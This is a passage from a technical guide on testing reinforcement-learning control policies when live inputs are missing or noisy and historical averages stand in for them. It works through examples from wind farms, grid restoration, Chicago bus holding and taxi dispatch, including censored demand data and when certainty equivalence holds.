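For inputs that are inaccurate but not missing, the operator can add errors of increasing size, starting from zero. The run with zero error should reproduce the policy's normal performance, which checks that the test is set up correctly. The most useful result is the error size at which performance falls to that of a policy trained without the input, because the operator would do better to use that other policy when errors are larger.

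Pla, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Lookahead*, raised the noise in this way for a simulated wind farm. The farm announces how much electricity it will deliver and pays a penalty for any shortfall, so a controller stores surplus energy in a battery and releases it when production is low. The controller knows the current electricity price and the current mismatch between actual and announced production. It also receives forecasts of both for the next one to three steps. The researchers turned each true value $x$ into a forecast

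$$\hat{x} = x(1 + \sigma \xi)$$

where $\xi$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution, and they raised $\sigma$ from 0 to 1. At $\sigma = 1$, about 16% of the mismatch forecasts have the wrong sign, which makes a surplus look like a shortage or the reverse.

Two features of this test are worth copying. Every controller faced the same 3,000 steps of wind and prices with the same ten sets of random errors, so none did better because it had an easier run. The researchers also included two baselines that use no forecasts. One assumes that the current price and mismatch will persist, and the other is the best such policy for their model of the system.

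A controller that accounts for the noise in its forecasts can give them less weight, so in principle it should never do much worse than the best policy without forecasts, whereas a controller that treats every forecast as exact can. Running both kinds would distinguish the loss caused by missing information from the loss caused by the substitute, provided that the controllers differ in nothing else. Pla and colleagues included both kinds and report substantially better performance for their own planner, which turns forecasts into probabilities. But their planner also assigns a value to the charge left in the battery when the forecast ends, while the controllers that treat forecasts as exact do not, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two differences. They also make a cleaner comparison between two controllers with the same objective and forecasts, one of which replans after every step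 while the other carries out a whole block of actions first.

When a test involves a forecast, it matters how often the controller can change its plan. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) studies a smaller version of the wind-farm problem, based on 52,404 records of wind and Californian prices. Its policy without predictions responds to the battery, the wind and the price at every step, while a policy that commits to a block of actions cannot respond if the wind differs from the forecast. Comparing only these two would not separate the value of the forecast from the loss from committing early.

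The wind-farm benchmark comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* (2025). The first forecast step brought the largest single improvement. Longer forecasts saved more money when they were accurate, but were more sensitive to errors.

A similar pattern appears in *Toward Adaptive Grid Resilience* (ul Abdeen, Gill and Jin, 2026), which simulates a local power network that a disaster has cut off from the main grid. A controller has six hours to restore power to 15 critical loads, using a battery, a small fuel-burning turbine, and solar and wind power that it can only forecast. Its score rises with the amount of high-priority load it restores and falls if it has to cut a load off again. The planner in the table below recalculates its plan at every step and treats the forecast as accurate. The learned controllers differ in how many hours ahead their forecasts reach.

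| Forecast error | Planner | Learned, 1 hour | Learned, 2 hours | Learned, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19.98 | 18.18 | 18.95 | 18.94 |
| 5% | 18.63 | 18.65 | 18.59 | 18.56 |
| 10% | 17.28 | 16.63 | 18.29 | 15.81 |
| 15% | 15.10 | 18.63 | 17.58 | 15.79 |
| 20% | 14.57 | 18.48 | 17.96 | 15.19 |
| 25% | 12.86 | 16.70 | 16.64 | 14.07 |

The planner scores highest with perfect forecasts, but it loses 36% of its score when the forecast error reaches 25%, compared with 12% for the learned controller with two-hour forecasts.

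However, ul Abdeen and colleagues trained a separate learned controller at each error level, so each had already adapted to the errors in its test. The learned controllers' losses therefore come mostly from missing information, while the planner's losses also include the harm from trusting bad forecasts. An operator who has trained a single policy on accurate forecasts needs a different measurement. They can get it by testing the controller trained at 0% error with 25% error and comparing the result with 16.64, the score of the two-hour controller trained at 25% error.

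In the column for one-hour forecasts, the score rises from 16.63 at 10% error to 18.63 at 15%, although worse forecasts should not help. A difference of two points between neighbouring rows may therefore come from chance in training. Repeating the training several times at each error level would show how large that variation is.

Independent errors, such as those in the wind-farm test, leave out much of what goes wrong in practice. Pla and colleagues name biased and correlated errors as a subject for future work. If $n$ inputs each have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two of those errors have correlation $\rho$, the error in the average of the inputs has standard deviation

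$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

For the taxi company's 30 districts, the error in average demand has a standard deviation of $0.18\sigma$ if the district errors are independent and $0.57\sigma$ if their correlation is 0.3. If the errors are correlated to that degree, a test with independent noise reproduces only about a third of the error in average demand. A simple fix is to draw one error for the whole city each evening and add a smaller separate error for each district. The operator should also run a test in which every reading is too high or too low by the same proportion.

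### Replaying recorded outages

Gaps that a simulator creates at random are usually shorter than real outages and come at the wrong times. The live system's logs contain the start and end of each outage, so the operator can hide the same inputs for the same periods in the simulator.

The timing of failures matters if inputs fail more often in certain conditions. The passenger counter that fails on 60% of crowded trips and 5% of quiet ones loses 21.5% of its readings overall. Suppose a tester removes a random 21.5% of readings and fills the gaps with the historical average of 16 passengers. Crowded trips carry 50 passengers and quiet ones carry 10, so the substitute is 34 too low for a crowded trip and 6 too high for a quiet one. In the test, 30% of the lost readings come from crowded trips, so the average error is about 14 passengers. In service, 84% of the lost readings come from crowded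 trips, and the average error is about 29.

The test has to replay each recorded outage with the conditions from the same day. Replaying a Saturday night's outage with a quiet Monday's passengers would remove the link between crowding and failure. Because the counter failed that Saturday, the operator needs another source for the true passenger numbers, such as ticket sales.

A year of logs may contain only one or two long outages, so it makes sense to test outages longer than any on record. The tests should also include longer delays than usual, because a single extra step of delay can cause a sudden loss, as in Chen and colleagues' two-state system.

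### Letting the policy act

A simpler test uses recorded data instead of a simulator. The tester replaces some recorded readings with historical averages and measures how much the policy's output changes. But the policy's actions don't affect the next recorded reading, so the test can't show how errors might build up in deployment.

Suppose traffic on the bus line typically changes a bus's deviation by half a minute between stops. With the policy $u = -x$ and correct readings, the deviation has a standard deviation of 0.51 minutes. If a tester replaces every recorded reading with the average, which is 0, the policy's correction typically changes by 0.51 minutes, and the change is no larger at the tenth stop than at the first. But if the policy controls the buses using those substitutes, the standard deviation after ten stops is 5.6 minutes, so the test on recorded data underestimates the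 problem by a factor of eleven.

Recorded data can show that an input is harmless to lose. If the records come from the same policy, and replacing the input with a substitute never changes an action, the system would have followed the same course with the substitute, so the loss over that period is zero.

A closed-loop test depends on a simulator that responds realistically to the policy's actions. Tresca and colleagues trained a taxi policy in a coarse simulator, where travel times did not depend on the fleet's actions, and then tested it in a detailed one with traffic lights and congestion. It earned $36,400 there, compared with $36,700 for a policy trained in the detailed simulator. This suggests that the coarse simulator was good enough for training in normal conditions. An operator would still need to repeat the check with faulty inputs, because they can lead to fleet arrangements that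 neither simulator's designers anticipated.

### Bad episodes beside the mean

An average over all episodes can hide a serious failure, because most evenings are ordinary and a policy may hardly need its live inputs on them. In simulations of Brooklyn by Tresca and colleagues, a policy trained only on that area earned $56,400 in normal conditions, while a planner with perfect foresight earned $57,200. When demand suddenly shifted in one neighbourhood, the policy earned $24,700 and the planner $57,500. If such a shift happens on one evening in 20, the policy earns about 4% less than the planner on average, but 57% less on the evening of the shift.

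The value of accurate information changes in the same way. In normal conditions, a planner with noisy demand forecasts earned only $700 less than the one with perfect foresight, but with the sudden shift it earned $10,000 less. A historical average is furthest from the truth on the evenings that matter most, so tests on ordinary evenings would wrongly suggest that the company could manage without exact demand figures.

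In *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee* (2025), Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues trained policies for a fleet of 18,000 vehicles on taxi records from Shenzhen, then tested them with the demand altered in three ways. Adding a little random noise hardly changed the share of districts with a free car. Shuffling the demand rates across the evening slightly raised this share for two of the three policies. The share also rose when no cars were repositioning, so the increase probably came from the shuffled demand being easier to serve rather than from the policies adapting well.

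The third change was a surge of requests between 8 and 9 p.m. in four small zones where few taxis usually wait. With 1,300 requests, policies that had to keep free cars spread across the city served 70–85% of them. Doing nothing and two rules based on linear programming served 30–40%. A policy trained only to match historical demand did worst because it had left very few cars nearby. With 5,200 requests, even the best policy served less than half.

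The choice of measure could also have hidden these failures. The four zones are among 471 in the service area, so failures there would barely change a citywide average. Jusup and colleagues also point out that their measure of access counts a zone as served if it contains even one free car. Their policies therefore still scored well during the surge, while many customers got no ride.

These tests changed the real demand, so they mainly show how a policy copes with a new situation. To measure the effect of a bad input, the tester has to vary the demand and the reading separately. If a concert causes a surge while the policy still receives the historical average, the test measures the harm done by the substitute. If the feed reports a surge when demand is normal, the test measures the harm done by a false reading. In both cases, the tester has to compare the result with a run in which the reading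 matches the demand.

A useful report gives the mean loss, the average loss over the worst 5% of episodes, and the loss during outages separately from the loss over the whole year. Estimating the average over the worst episodes takes many more runs than estimating the mean. Jusup and colleagues averaged ten runs for each result, which is reasonable for comparing typical performance. But a policy that fails in 26% of episodes still has a 5% chance of completing ten without a failure. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with 95% confidence, an operator needs about 300 episodes without a failure.

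## Building a historical average to replace a live input

In 2022 and 2023, supervisors on two Chicago bus routes used a learned policy to tell drivers how long to wait at a stop. The policy had no live passenger counts, so it relied on historical averages from the first day. Rodriguez and colleagues built it, and to their knowledge it was the first use of reinforcement learning to control buses in live service. The pilots give a practical example of how to build historical averages. They also show how hard it is to measure afterwards how much using the averages hurt the policy's performance.

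### The Chicago pilots

Holding a bus for a minute or two widens the gap to the bus in front and narrows the gap to the bus behind. The Chicago policy chooses the length of the hold, in steps of 30 seconds, from six inputs:

- the gap in minutes to the bus ahead
- the predicted gap to the bus behind
- the gap between the bus ahead and the one before it
- the bus's position along the route
- the number of passengers on board
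- the number of passengers boarding at the stop

The two passenger figures are separate because holding a bus delays the people on it but can help those waiting at stops. The gaps come from live arrival predictions, but data from the agency's automatic passenger counters are typically not available in real time. The system therefore estimates the number of people waiting by multiplying the observed gap by the average boarding rate for that time of day, taken from past counts. It also estimates the load from period averages and the gap. Because time of day is not among the six inputs, these estimates are also the policy's only direct indication that an hour is usually busy.

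Rodriguez and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator that treats every arrival and departure as an event. The simulator draws travel times between stops from recorded bus movements and tracks each passenger individually. Its demand patterns come from passenger counters and fare records. The reward depends on the waiting and riding times of passengers affected by a hold. Some training scenarios included drivers who waited for a random 50% to 100% of the instructed time.

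Because the simulator tracks every passenger, training could have used either true or estimated loads. The formula for the policy's inputs contains the estimates, which suggests that training used them too, but Rodriguez and colleagues never say so explicitly. This matters because a policy trained on true loads may depend on variation between buses that an average cannot reproduce. *Cooperative bus holding and stop-skipping* (Rodriguez, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes the method in more detail. Its abstract reports that the policy was robust to uncertain travel times and to operators who do not follow its advice, but does not mention errors in passenger loads.

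The pilots had safeguards against bad recommendations, and Rodriguez and colleagues name missing or noisy inputs as one possible cause. The system limited the length of holds and recommended none if the bus would already leave more than five minutes late. It also displayed the result of a simpler rule that needs no passenger data, which supervisors could use if the policy's advice looked wrong. This even-headway rule holds the bus for

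$$h = \max\left(\frac{H_b - H_a}{2},\, 0\right)$$

where $H_a$ is the gap to the bus ahead and $H_b$ the predicted gap to the bus behind. If the gaps are 4 and 12 minutes, the rule holds the bus for 4 minutes, which makes both gaps 8.

### What the passenger figures contribute

A simplified calculation shows what a policy can gain from knowing the passenger numbers. Suppose $L$ people are on the bus and $\Lambda$ people a minute arrive, in total, at the stops ahead. People who arrive at random wait half a gap on average, so the total waiting time grows with the square of each gap. A hold of $h$ minutes also costs everyone on board $h$ minutes. The total to minimise is

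$$\frac{\Lambda}{2}\left[(H_a + h)^2 + (H_b - h)^2\right] + Lh$$

and, as long as the result is not negative, the best hold is

$$h = \frac{H_b - H_a}{2} - \frac{L}{2\Lambda}$$

The first term is the even-headway rule, and the passenger figures can only shorten the hold. With the same gaps, 30 people on board and 15 a minute arriving at the stops ahead, the best hold is 3 minutes, which saves 135 passenger-minutes, compared with 120 under the even-headway rule.

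Only the ratio of the two passenger figures matters here. On a day when demand is 60% above average along the whole route, the load is 48 and the arrival rate is 24, so the best hold is still 3 minutes. Using averages for both figures would do no harm, even though both would be far too low. But if the operator installed a live counter for the load and kept the average for arrivals, the formula would give a hold of 2.4 minutes instead of 3. Replacing one average with an accurate reading can therefore reduce performance if the errors in the two averages were cancelling out.

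The averages do cause a loss when the bus is unusual but the rest of the route is not. If a school group brings the load to 60, the best hold is 2 minutes and saves 60 passenger-minutes. A policy that still uses a load of 30 holds for 3 minutes and saves 45, while the even-headway rule saves nothing. This calculation does not account for buses filling up and leaving people behind.

Another option is to leave out passenger figures. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains a bus-holding policy on past GPS records, which contain no passenger numbers. Its inputs are the spacing to the buses ahead and behind, and the identity of the stop. The network can learn typical differences between stops from their identities, so this input can partly substitute for a historical average at each stop.

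### What the pilots measured

The first pilot ran for five days in October 2022 on route 81, where driver shortages were causing the agency to cancel 15–25% of scheduled trips. Supervisors adjusted departures from one terminal during the morning and afternoon peaks. The second ran for two weeks in November 2023 on route 66, with holds at stops along the way during the afternoon. Rodriguez and colleagues compared each pilot with the two weeks before it:

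| Before → during | Route 81, morning | Route 81, afternoon | Route 66, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips per day | 20.7 → 21.2 | 20.9 → 22.2 | 43.3 → 41.7 |
| Average wait, minutes | 7.25 → 6.62 | 8.28 → 6.63 | 5.13 → 4.83 |
| Load exceeded on one trip in ten | 56.0 → 54.0 | 65.0 → 54.9 | 60.0 → 56.7 |

They calculated the waits from the gaps between buses, assuming that riders arrive at random.

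The largest improvement, on route 81 in the afternoon, had several causes. More buses ran during the pilot, which alone would have reduced the wait by about half a minute if the gaps between buses had been as regular as before. The agency also assigned an extra supervisor to the route, and the usual afternoon supervisor had been less effective than the morning one. Drivers followed only 28 of 80 instructions to within 45 seconds.

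Route 66 gives better evidence that the holds themselves helped. Fewer buses ran, and drivers followed 99 of 174 instructions. Waits were the same or longer at stops before the holding points but shorter at stops after them. A general change, such as lighter traffic, would probably have affected both groups of stops.

Neither pilot can show how much performance was lost by using passenger estimates, because no comparison used true loads. The results also don't separate holds that the policy recommended from holds based on the even-headway rule. On route 81, the load estimate could have had little effect anyway, because a bus is empty when it starts from a terminal.

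The agency could still get a rough answer from its records, since the counters store the true loads. It could feed those loads to the policy after the event and count how many recommendations change by 30 seconds or more. If hardly any change, the estimates do little harm. If many do, the agency would need to simulate both versions to measure the loss.

### Calculating and scaling a rate

If a related quantity is still available live, an operator can use it to scale the average. Suppose 1.5 passengers a minute arrive at a stop on average. The estimate is 12 boardings after an 8-minute gap between buses and 21 after a 14-minute gap. A plain average of past boardings would be 12 in both cases.

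Scaling by the gap does not correct for an unusual day. If 2.4 passengers arrive per minute, 19.2 board after the 8-minute gap, and the estimate of 12 is 7.2 too low. After a 14-minute gap, the estimate is 12.6 too low, so the error is largest for the most delayed buses.

The method also assumes that people arrive without consulting a timetable, which is typical of frequent services. On an hourly route, many passengers arrive shortly before the scheduled time, so a bus that is ten minutes late does not pick up a sixth more passengers. An operator can check the assumption by comparing past boardings after short and long gaps between buses.

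The rate should be total boardings divided by total minutes. If 6 people board after a 2-minute gap and 14 after a 14-minute gap, the rate is 20 people in 16 minutes, or 1.25 a minute. Calculating a rate for each bus and averaging the two gives 2 a minute, because the short gap then counts as much as the long one.

The passenger arrival rate must be calculated from the actual gaps between buses. If the timetable has a bus every 8 minutes but the agency cancels a fifth of trips, the average gap is 10 minutes. At 1.5 passengers a minute, each bus picks up 15 people on average. Dividing 15 by the scheduled 8 minutes gives a rate of almost 1.9 passengers a minute, which is 25% too high.

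The load is harder to scale, because it depends on the gaps at all the earlier stops. If a bus left the terminal 4 minutes behind the one in front and the gap has grown steadily to 8 minutes, the average gap along the way was 6 minutes. Scaling the usual load by the current gap would then overestimate the actual load by about a third. It is more accurate to estimate the boardings at each earlier stop from the gap there, then subtract the estimated alightings.

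### Choosing the past readings

An average should use past readings from similar conditions, such as the same hour, type of day, place and weather. Each condition is useful only if it changes the mean and the operator knows its value when making the decision. The benefit also depends on how the policy uses the input. In *Real-time holding control for high-frequency transit with dynamics*, Sánchez-Martínez, Koutsopoulos and Wilson (2016) used simulations to compare bus holding based on time-varying demand and running times with holding based on fixed values. The time-varying values helped most when demand was so high that buses could leave people behind.

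Each condition added to a historical average leaves fewer readings to compute it from. *MOVI* (Oda and Joe-Wong, 2018) built a taxi simulator from New York trip records. One of its dispatch methods used a table of how often trips from one zone end in another, for every hour of the week. With 226 zones, the table has about 8.6 million cells, and the 12.8 million trips available to build it average 1.5 per cell. Most taxi trips are in a small part of the city, so many cells must be empty.

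A standard remedy is to combine the average for a sparse cell with that of a larger group:

$$\hat r = \frac{n\,\bar r_{\text{cell}} + k\,\bar r_{\text{group}}}{n + k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of readings in the cell, and $k$ is the variance between days within a cell divided by the variance between the true means of different cells. If the standard deviation is 0.45 passengers a minute between days within a cell and 0.15 between the true cell means, $k$ is 9. If three rainy Sundays averaged 2.1 passengers a minute and all Sundays averaged 1.5, the estimate for a rainy Sunday is 1.65. With the same average from 30 rainy Sundays, it would be about 1.96.

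The operator also has to decide how far back to go. A longer period reduces the effect of chance but includes older readings that may no longer apply. Suppose the mean rate for a weekday hour rises by 0.01 passengers a minute each week. If the days vary independently, an average over the last $n$ weeks has an expected squared error of about

$$\frac{0.45^2}{5n} + \left(0.01 \cdot \frac{n+1}{2}\right)^2$$

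The first term comes from chance variation in the readings, with five readings a week, and the second comes from the age of the data. Their sum is smallest with nine weeks of data, when the typical error in predicting a single day's rate is 0.46 passengers a minute. The error would be 0.47 with two weeks of data and 0.52 with a full year.

Even if the operator knew the mean exactly, the error would still be 0.45. Once an average is reasonably good, refining it further reduces the error very little, because most of the remaining error comes from differences between days. To check whether an average has reached that point, the operator can calculate it without the most recent weeks, then compare its errors in those weeks with the normal variation between days.

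### Demand that nobody recorded

These calculations assume that the archive contains what the operator wants to estimate. Demand records often contain only the demand that the service met. *Estimating Real Demand Using a Flipped Queueing Model* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes real demand, the number of people who come for a shared bike or scooter, from observed demand, the number who take one. If a station is empty, the records look the same whether nobody came or twenty people came and left.

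Demand records can be censored, meaning that above some limit they show only that the limit was reached. Gammelli and Rodrigues (2020), in *Estimating Latent Demand of Shared Mobility through Censored Gaussian Processes*, note that observed demand cannot exceed the available supply. Li, Alharbi and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, warn that even high-quality demand records can give biased predictions, because past demand depends on past supply.

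A simulator can have the same bias. Oda and Joe-Wong used recorded taxi trips as simulated ride requests, so their simulation included only people who had found a taxi. Their learned policy reduced the share of rejected requests by 76% compared with no repositioning, but the test could not include people who had given up in places with too few taxis.

A dispatch policy that uses averages of censored data can make the bias worse. Suppose the harbour has either 6 or 18 customers on a Tuesday evening, with equal probability, and the taxi company keeps 10 cars there. Each car takes one customer, and any customers left over give up. The company records 6 or 10 trips, which average 8, although the true mean demand is 12. If it then sends 8 cars, it records 6 or 8 trips, and the average falls to 7. With 7 cars it falls to 6.5, and it continues towards 6, half the true demand. Each reduction seems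 justified, because the average number of recorded trips is always below the number of cars sent.

Yang and colleagues describe several ways to correct for censoring. One, which Albiński and colleagues used in 2018, replaces the censored records with the mean of uncensored records from the same period. This works if the shortage was unrelated to demand, for instance if cars were in the workshop. At the harbour it would make the estimate worse, because only the quiet evenings are uncensored, and their mean is 6.

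Gammelli and Rodrigues instead build the limit into the statistical model. If customers took all 10 cars, the model treats demand as at least 10, while an ordinary average would count it as exactly 10. The operator has to know which records are censored, meaning that they reached the limit, and estimates of demand above the limit depend on the assumed shape of the distribution. Yang and colleagues add that such methods may do worse when supply is short for so long that most records are censored.

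Their method uses how long vehicles stay available before someone takes them. If 12 people an hour come to a station at random times, a single bike there lasts five minutes on average. Suppose a van delivers one bike every 15 minutes. The records then show only about four trips an hour, but the bikes' average wait of five minutes implies the true rate of 12 people an hour. The full method handles more complicated cases and assumes that both users and vehicles arrive at random. It outperformed earlier methods on simulated data, where the true demand is known. A company can also check its estimates directly by sending extra cars to the harbour on a few randomly chosen evenings.

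### Other faults in the archive

Whole days can be missing for a reason, like the readings from the passenger counter that fails in crowds. A data link may fail more often in storms, or an analyst may delete unusually busy days as errors. Before using an average, the operator should use another source, such as ticket sales, to check whether the missing days differ from the recorded ones.

Averaging holidays together with ordinary days gives a figure that is inaccurate for both. Suppose an ordinary Monday has 1.5 passengers a minute, and one Monday in nine is a holiday with 0.6. The average of all nine is 1.4, which is slightly too low for ordinary Mondays and more than twice the holiday figure. Keeping a separate average for holidays solves this if there are enough past holidays to average.

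Historical averages for events such as concerts also need a calendar with reliable times. In a simulation in *Event-Driven Holding Control for High-Frequency Transit* (Sánchez-Martínez, Koutsopoulos and Wilson, 2015), allowing for an event significantly improved bus holding if the event was known in advance, but had little effect if it was a surprise. Getting the event's time wrong could make the holding decisions counterproductive. An average for concert evenings may therefore make decisions worse if the concert ends an hour late.

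A timetable change makes some averages obsolete immediately. If buses start running every 8 minutes instead of every 10, average boardings fall from 15 to 12 at the same arrival rate, so storing rates per minute is safer than storing counts per bus. A lasting change in the arrival rate shows up only gradually in the average. If the rate rises from 1.5 to 1.8 passengers per minute, a nine-week average has reached only 1.6 three weeks later. After a known change, the operator can start a new average and combine it with the old one using the formula for sparse cells.

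Earlier control decisions also affect the archive, even if nothing is censored. On route 81, the 90th-percentile load on afternoon trips fell from 65.0 to 54.9 during the pilot. Averages from before the pilot therefore describe a more uneven service than the one the policy was helping to run. Scaling by the gap corrects part of this, because more regular gaps were one reason the load fell. If the averages are updated and the policy later stops working, they will describe a better-controlled service than the one then running.

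### What an unbiased average leaves out

An average can be correct over many days and still omit much of the information a live input would give the policy. At the stop where passengers arrive at an average of 1.5 a minute, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 0.45, the average after an 8-minute gap is 12 boardings. The actual number has a standard deviation of about 5. About half of the variance comes from differences between days, and the rest comes from the random arrival of individual passengers.

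Using an average removes the extremes. About one bus in 20 picks up more than 20 people after such a gap, but the policy receives the average, 12, every time. If it learned in training to shorten the hold for very crowded buses, it will never do so after an ordinary gap. The average may also be a value that never occurs. If buses carry either 10 or 50 passengers and the mean is 22, the policy acts on a load that no bus has. Whether it should still use that number depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

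Substituting an average also changes how the inputs relate to one another. Suppose the gap has a mean of 8 minutes and a standard deviation of 3, and varies independently of the arrival rate. The true correlation between the gap and the number of boardings is then 0.66. A fixed average reduces it to zero, because the policy receives the same boardings figure after a long gap as after a short one. An average scaled by the gap raises it to 1. The scaled estimate reproduces 43% of the variance in boardings, but it gives the policy no information beyond the gap and the usual rate.

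The two passenger inputs in Chicago could be linked in the same artificial way. If the operator scales both the load and the boardings by the current gap, their ratio is the same for every bus at a given stop and time of day. The policy then cannot distinguish a full bus with few people boarding from an empty one with many, which was the purpose of having two inputs.

In practice, the gap between buses and the arrival rate are related. On a busy day, buses spend longer at stops and the gaps become more uneven, so a long gap is a sign that demand may be above average. Multiplying the gap by the usual rate therefore tends to give too low an estimate for the buses with the longest gaps. The operator can correct for this by calculating separate rates for short and long gaps. It can also update the estimate with other live readings from the same day, though the result is then a forecast rather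 than a historical average.

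## When acting on the average is right and when it is costly

Suppose the harbour has either 4 or 16 customers each evening, with equal probability, and the taxi company must send its cars before it knows which. The average is 10. If a mistake costs the square of the difference between cars and customers, the company should send 10. But if each unserved customer costs 3 and each idle car costs 1, sending 10 cars costs twice as much on average as sending 16. Whether the company should act on the average therefore depends on what its mistakes cost.

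In control theory, "certainty equivalence" means acting on an estimate as if it were exact. A policy that receives a historical average in place of a live input does this automatically. In the 1950s, the economists Herbert Simon and Henri Theil worked out the conditions under which this is optimal.

### The result of Simon and Theil

Hansen and Sargent (2004), in *“Certainty Equivalence” and “Model Uncertainty”*, state the conditions under which acting on the average is right. The next state is a linear function of the current state, the action and random disturbances. Costs are quadratic, like the squared difference above. The disturbances are normally distributed, and the actions are unrestricted. Two separate calculations then give the best rule. The first finds the best action as if every unknown value were known, and the second replaces each unknown value in that solution with its mean,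 given everything observed so far.

Theil (1957), in *A Note on Certainty Equivalence in Dynamic Planning*, proved this for the first action of a plan. That is enough in practice, because the decision maker can take the first action, update the means and plan again.

For a single decision, the reason fits in one line. If the company sends $u$ cars and $D$ customers appear, the expected squared difference is

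$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u-D)^2\big] = \big(u-\mathbb{E}[D]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(D)$$

The number of cars doesn't affect the variance, so the company should send the mean, which makes the first term zero. With 4 or 16 customers the variance is 36, so sending 10 cars gives an average loss of 36. All of that loss comes from missing information, and none from the substitute.

*Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems* (Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli, 2014) explains why the argument extends to a sequence of decisions. If the cost of all later steps is a quadratic function of the next state, a disturbance added to that state again contributes only a constant. The best action is then linear in the current state. This makes the total cost quadratic one step earlier too, so the same reasoning applies at every step from the last back to the first.

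In a numerical check in QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence*, the best correction for a given deviation stays the same as the standard deviation of the disturbances rises from 0 to 3, but the expected cost rises with the variance. Acting on the mean can therefore be optimal and still give poor results, as it does on the bus line where deviations grow by 20% per stop and no readings are available.

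### A mean that uses current evidence

The mean in this result is the conditional mean, which, unlike a plain historical average, takes account of all current evidence. Suppose the past hour's pick-ups correctly indicate whether the harbour will be busy or quiet five times out of six. The conditional mean is then 14 customers after a busy hour and 6 after a quiet one. If the cost is the square of the error, acting on the conditional mean costs 20 on average, while acting on the historical average of 10 still costs 36. The company loses the extra 16 by using the substitute instead of the evidence it had.

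Losses from ignoring evidence also add up over time. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (Maynard-Zhang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy that acts on the conditional mean with an open-loop policy, which fixes all its actions in advance from the unconditional mean. Under the classical conditions, the conditional-mean policy is optimal, and the open-loop policy falls behind it by an amount proportional to the running time.

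A weighted average of recent values does not necessarily solve this. QuantEcon criticises economic models from the 1950s that forecast a quantity from its past values with fixed weights. The best weights depend on how the quantity changes over time, so weights that suited one period can be wrong in the next. The historical average equals the conditional mean only if the archive describes present conditions and nothing the operator can observe today gives more information about the missing input.

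### Systems that break the conditions

Some systems satisfy the conditions well enough for an average to be safe. In the simplified bus-holding calculation for Chicago, the total cost of a given hold is linear in the number of people on board and the passenger arrival rate. The expected cost therefore depends only on the means of those two figures, so using the means gives the best hold available without live counts.

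The remaining loss is also easy to calculate. According to *Regret Equals Integrated Covariance* (2026), it is half the covariance between the missing input and the decision, if the decision would change linearly with that input. When 15 passengers a minute arrive at the stops ahead, each extra person on board shortens the best hold by two seconds. If the load has a standard deviation of 15 people, not knowing it costs 3.75 passenger-minutes per hold on average. A typical hold saves 135, so a live passenger counter would add little here. (The calculation treats each hold in isolation and ignores full buses.)

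Acting on an average can fail badly if the unknown quantity multiplies the action. Suppose a bus will be 1.2 minutes late at the next stop unless the driver corrects it, and drivers follow instructions half the time. A policy based on the average response, as if every driver made exactly half the requested correction, would set the request at 2.4 minutes. Half the buses would then run 1.2 minutes early and the other half would stay 1.2 minutes late, so the mean squared deviation would be the same as with no instruction, whereas a request for 1.2 minutes would halve it.

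Limits on actions are another common problem. An early use of the theory was to plan production, inventories and the workforce in a factory. According to *Quadratic Criterion / Linear Dynamics*, a set of University of Iowa lecture notes, the resulting linear rule can give negative values for these quantities.

Limits on actions do not always matter, however. Chuang and colleagues prove that acting on the mean remains optimal for a single step with quadratic costs, even if the action has limits. Over several steps, a limit may restrict later actions after some disturbances but not others, and the variance then no longer adds the same amount to the cost of every choice. Their algorithm finds starting states from which this cannot happen. For a building heated and cooled through its floor slabs, those states covered the entire operating range.

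*Certainty Equivalence Control-Based Heuristics in Multi-Stage Convex Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Yan and Reiffers-Masson, 2023) studies systems that must never exceed certain limits. A plan based on means often violates these limits, so the controller has to recalculate it at each step or move the planned action to the nearest permitted one. The guaranteed maximum loss is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, or to its variance if the problem is smooth enough.

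### Four customers or sixteen

Taxi dispatch breaks the condition of quadratic costs, because unserved customers and idle cars cost different amounts. Suppose the trained policy sends as many cars as the demand figure it receives. With live demand it always sends the right number and the cost is 0. Without it, the cost depends on the number of cars as follows:

| Cars sent | Cost with 4 customers | Cost with 16 customers | Expected cost |
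|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| 10 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 16 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 10 |

For any number of cars $u$ between 4 and 16, the expected cost is

$$\tfrac12 (u-4) + \tfrac12 \cdot 3\,(16-u) = 22-u$$

Each additional car sits idle on a quiet evening, which costs 1, and serves a customer on a busy evening, which saves 3. Quiet and busy evenings are equally likely, so the car saves 1 on average. Beyond 16 cars, each extra car is idle every evening and adds 1 to the cost. The best fixed choice is therefore to send 16 cars, which costs 6.

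The loss from missing information is 6, because the cost is 0 with live demand and 6 with the best fixed number of cars. The policy that receives the average sends 10 cars, at a cost of 12, so the loss from the substitute is another 6. This second loss arises entirely because the policy sends six fewer cars than is best under the full distribution, and each missing car adds 1 to the average cost. The two losses are equal only by coincidence. If an unserved customer cost 5, the first loss would still be 6, but the second would be 12.

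If unserved customers and idle cars cost the same, every choice from 4 to 16 cars has an expected cost of 6, and the average does no harm. In general, the company should send the smallest number of cars that covers demand with probability at least

$$\frac{c_{\text{unserved}}}{c_{\text{unserved}}+c_{\text{idle}}}$$

which is 3/4 here. Four cars cover demand only half the time, so the company needs 16.

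Using the past hour's pick-ups to improve the estimate does not solve the problem by itself. A policy that sends the conditional mean of 6 or 14 cars has an average loss of 6.67, which is higher than if it ignored the pick-ups and always sent 16. A policy that used the probabilities would send 4 cars after a quiet hour and 16 after a busy one, for an average loss of 4.

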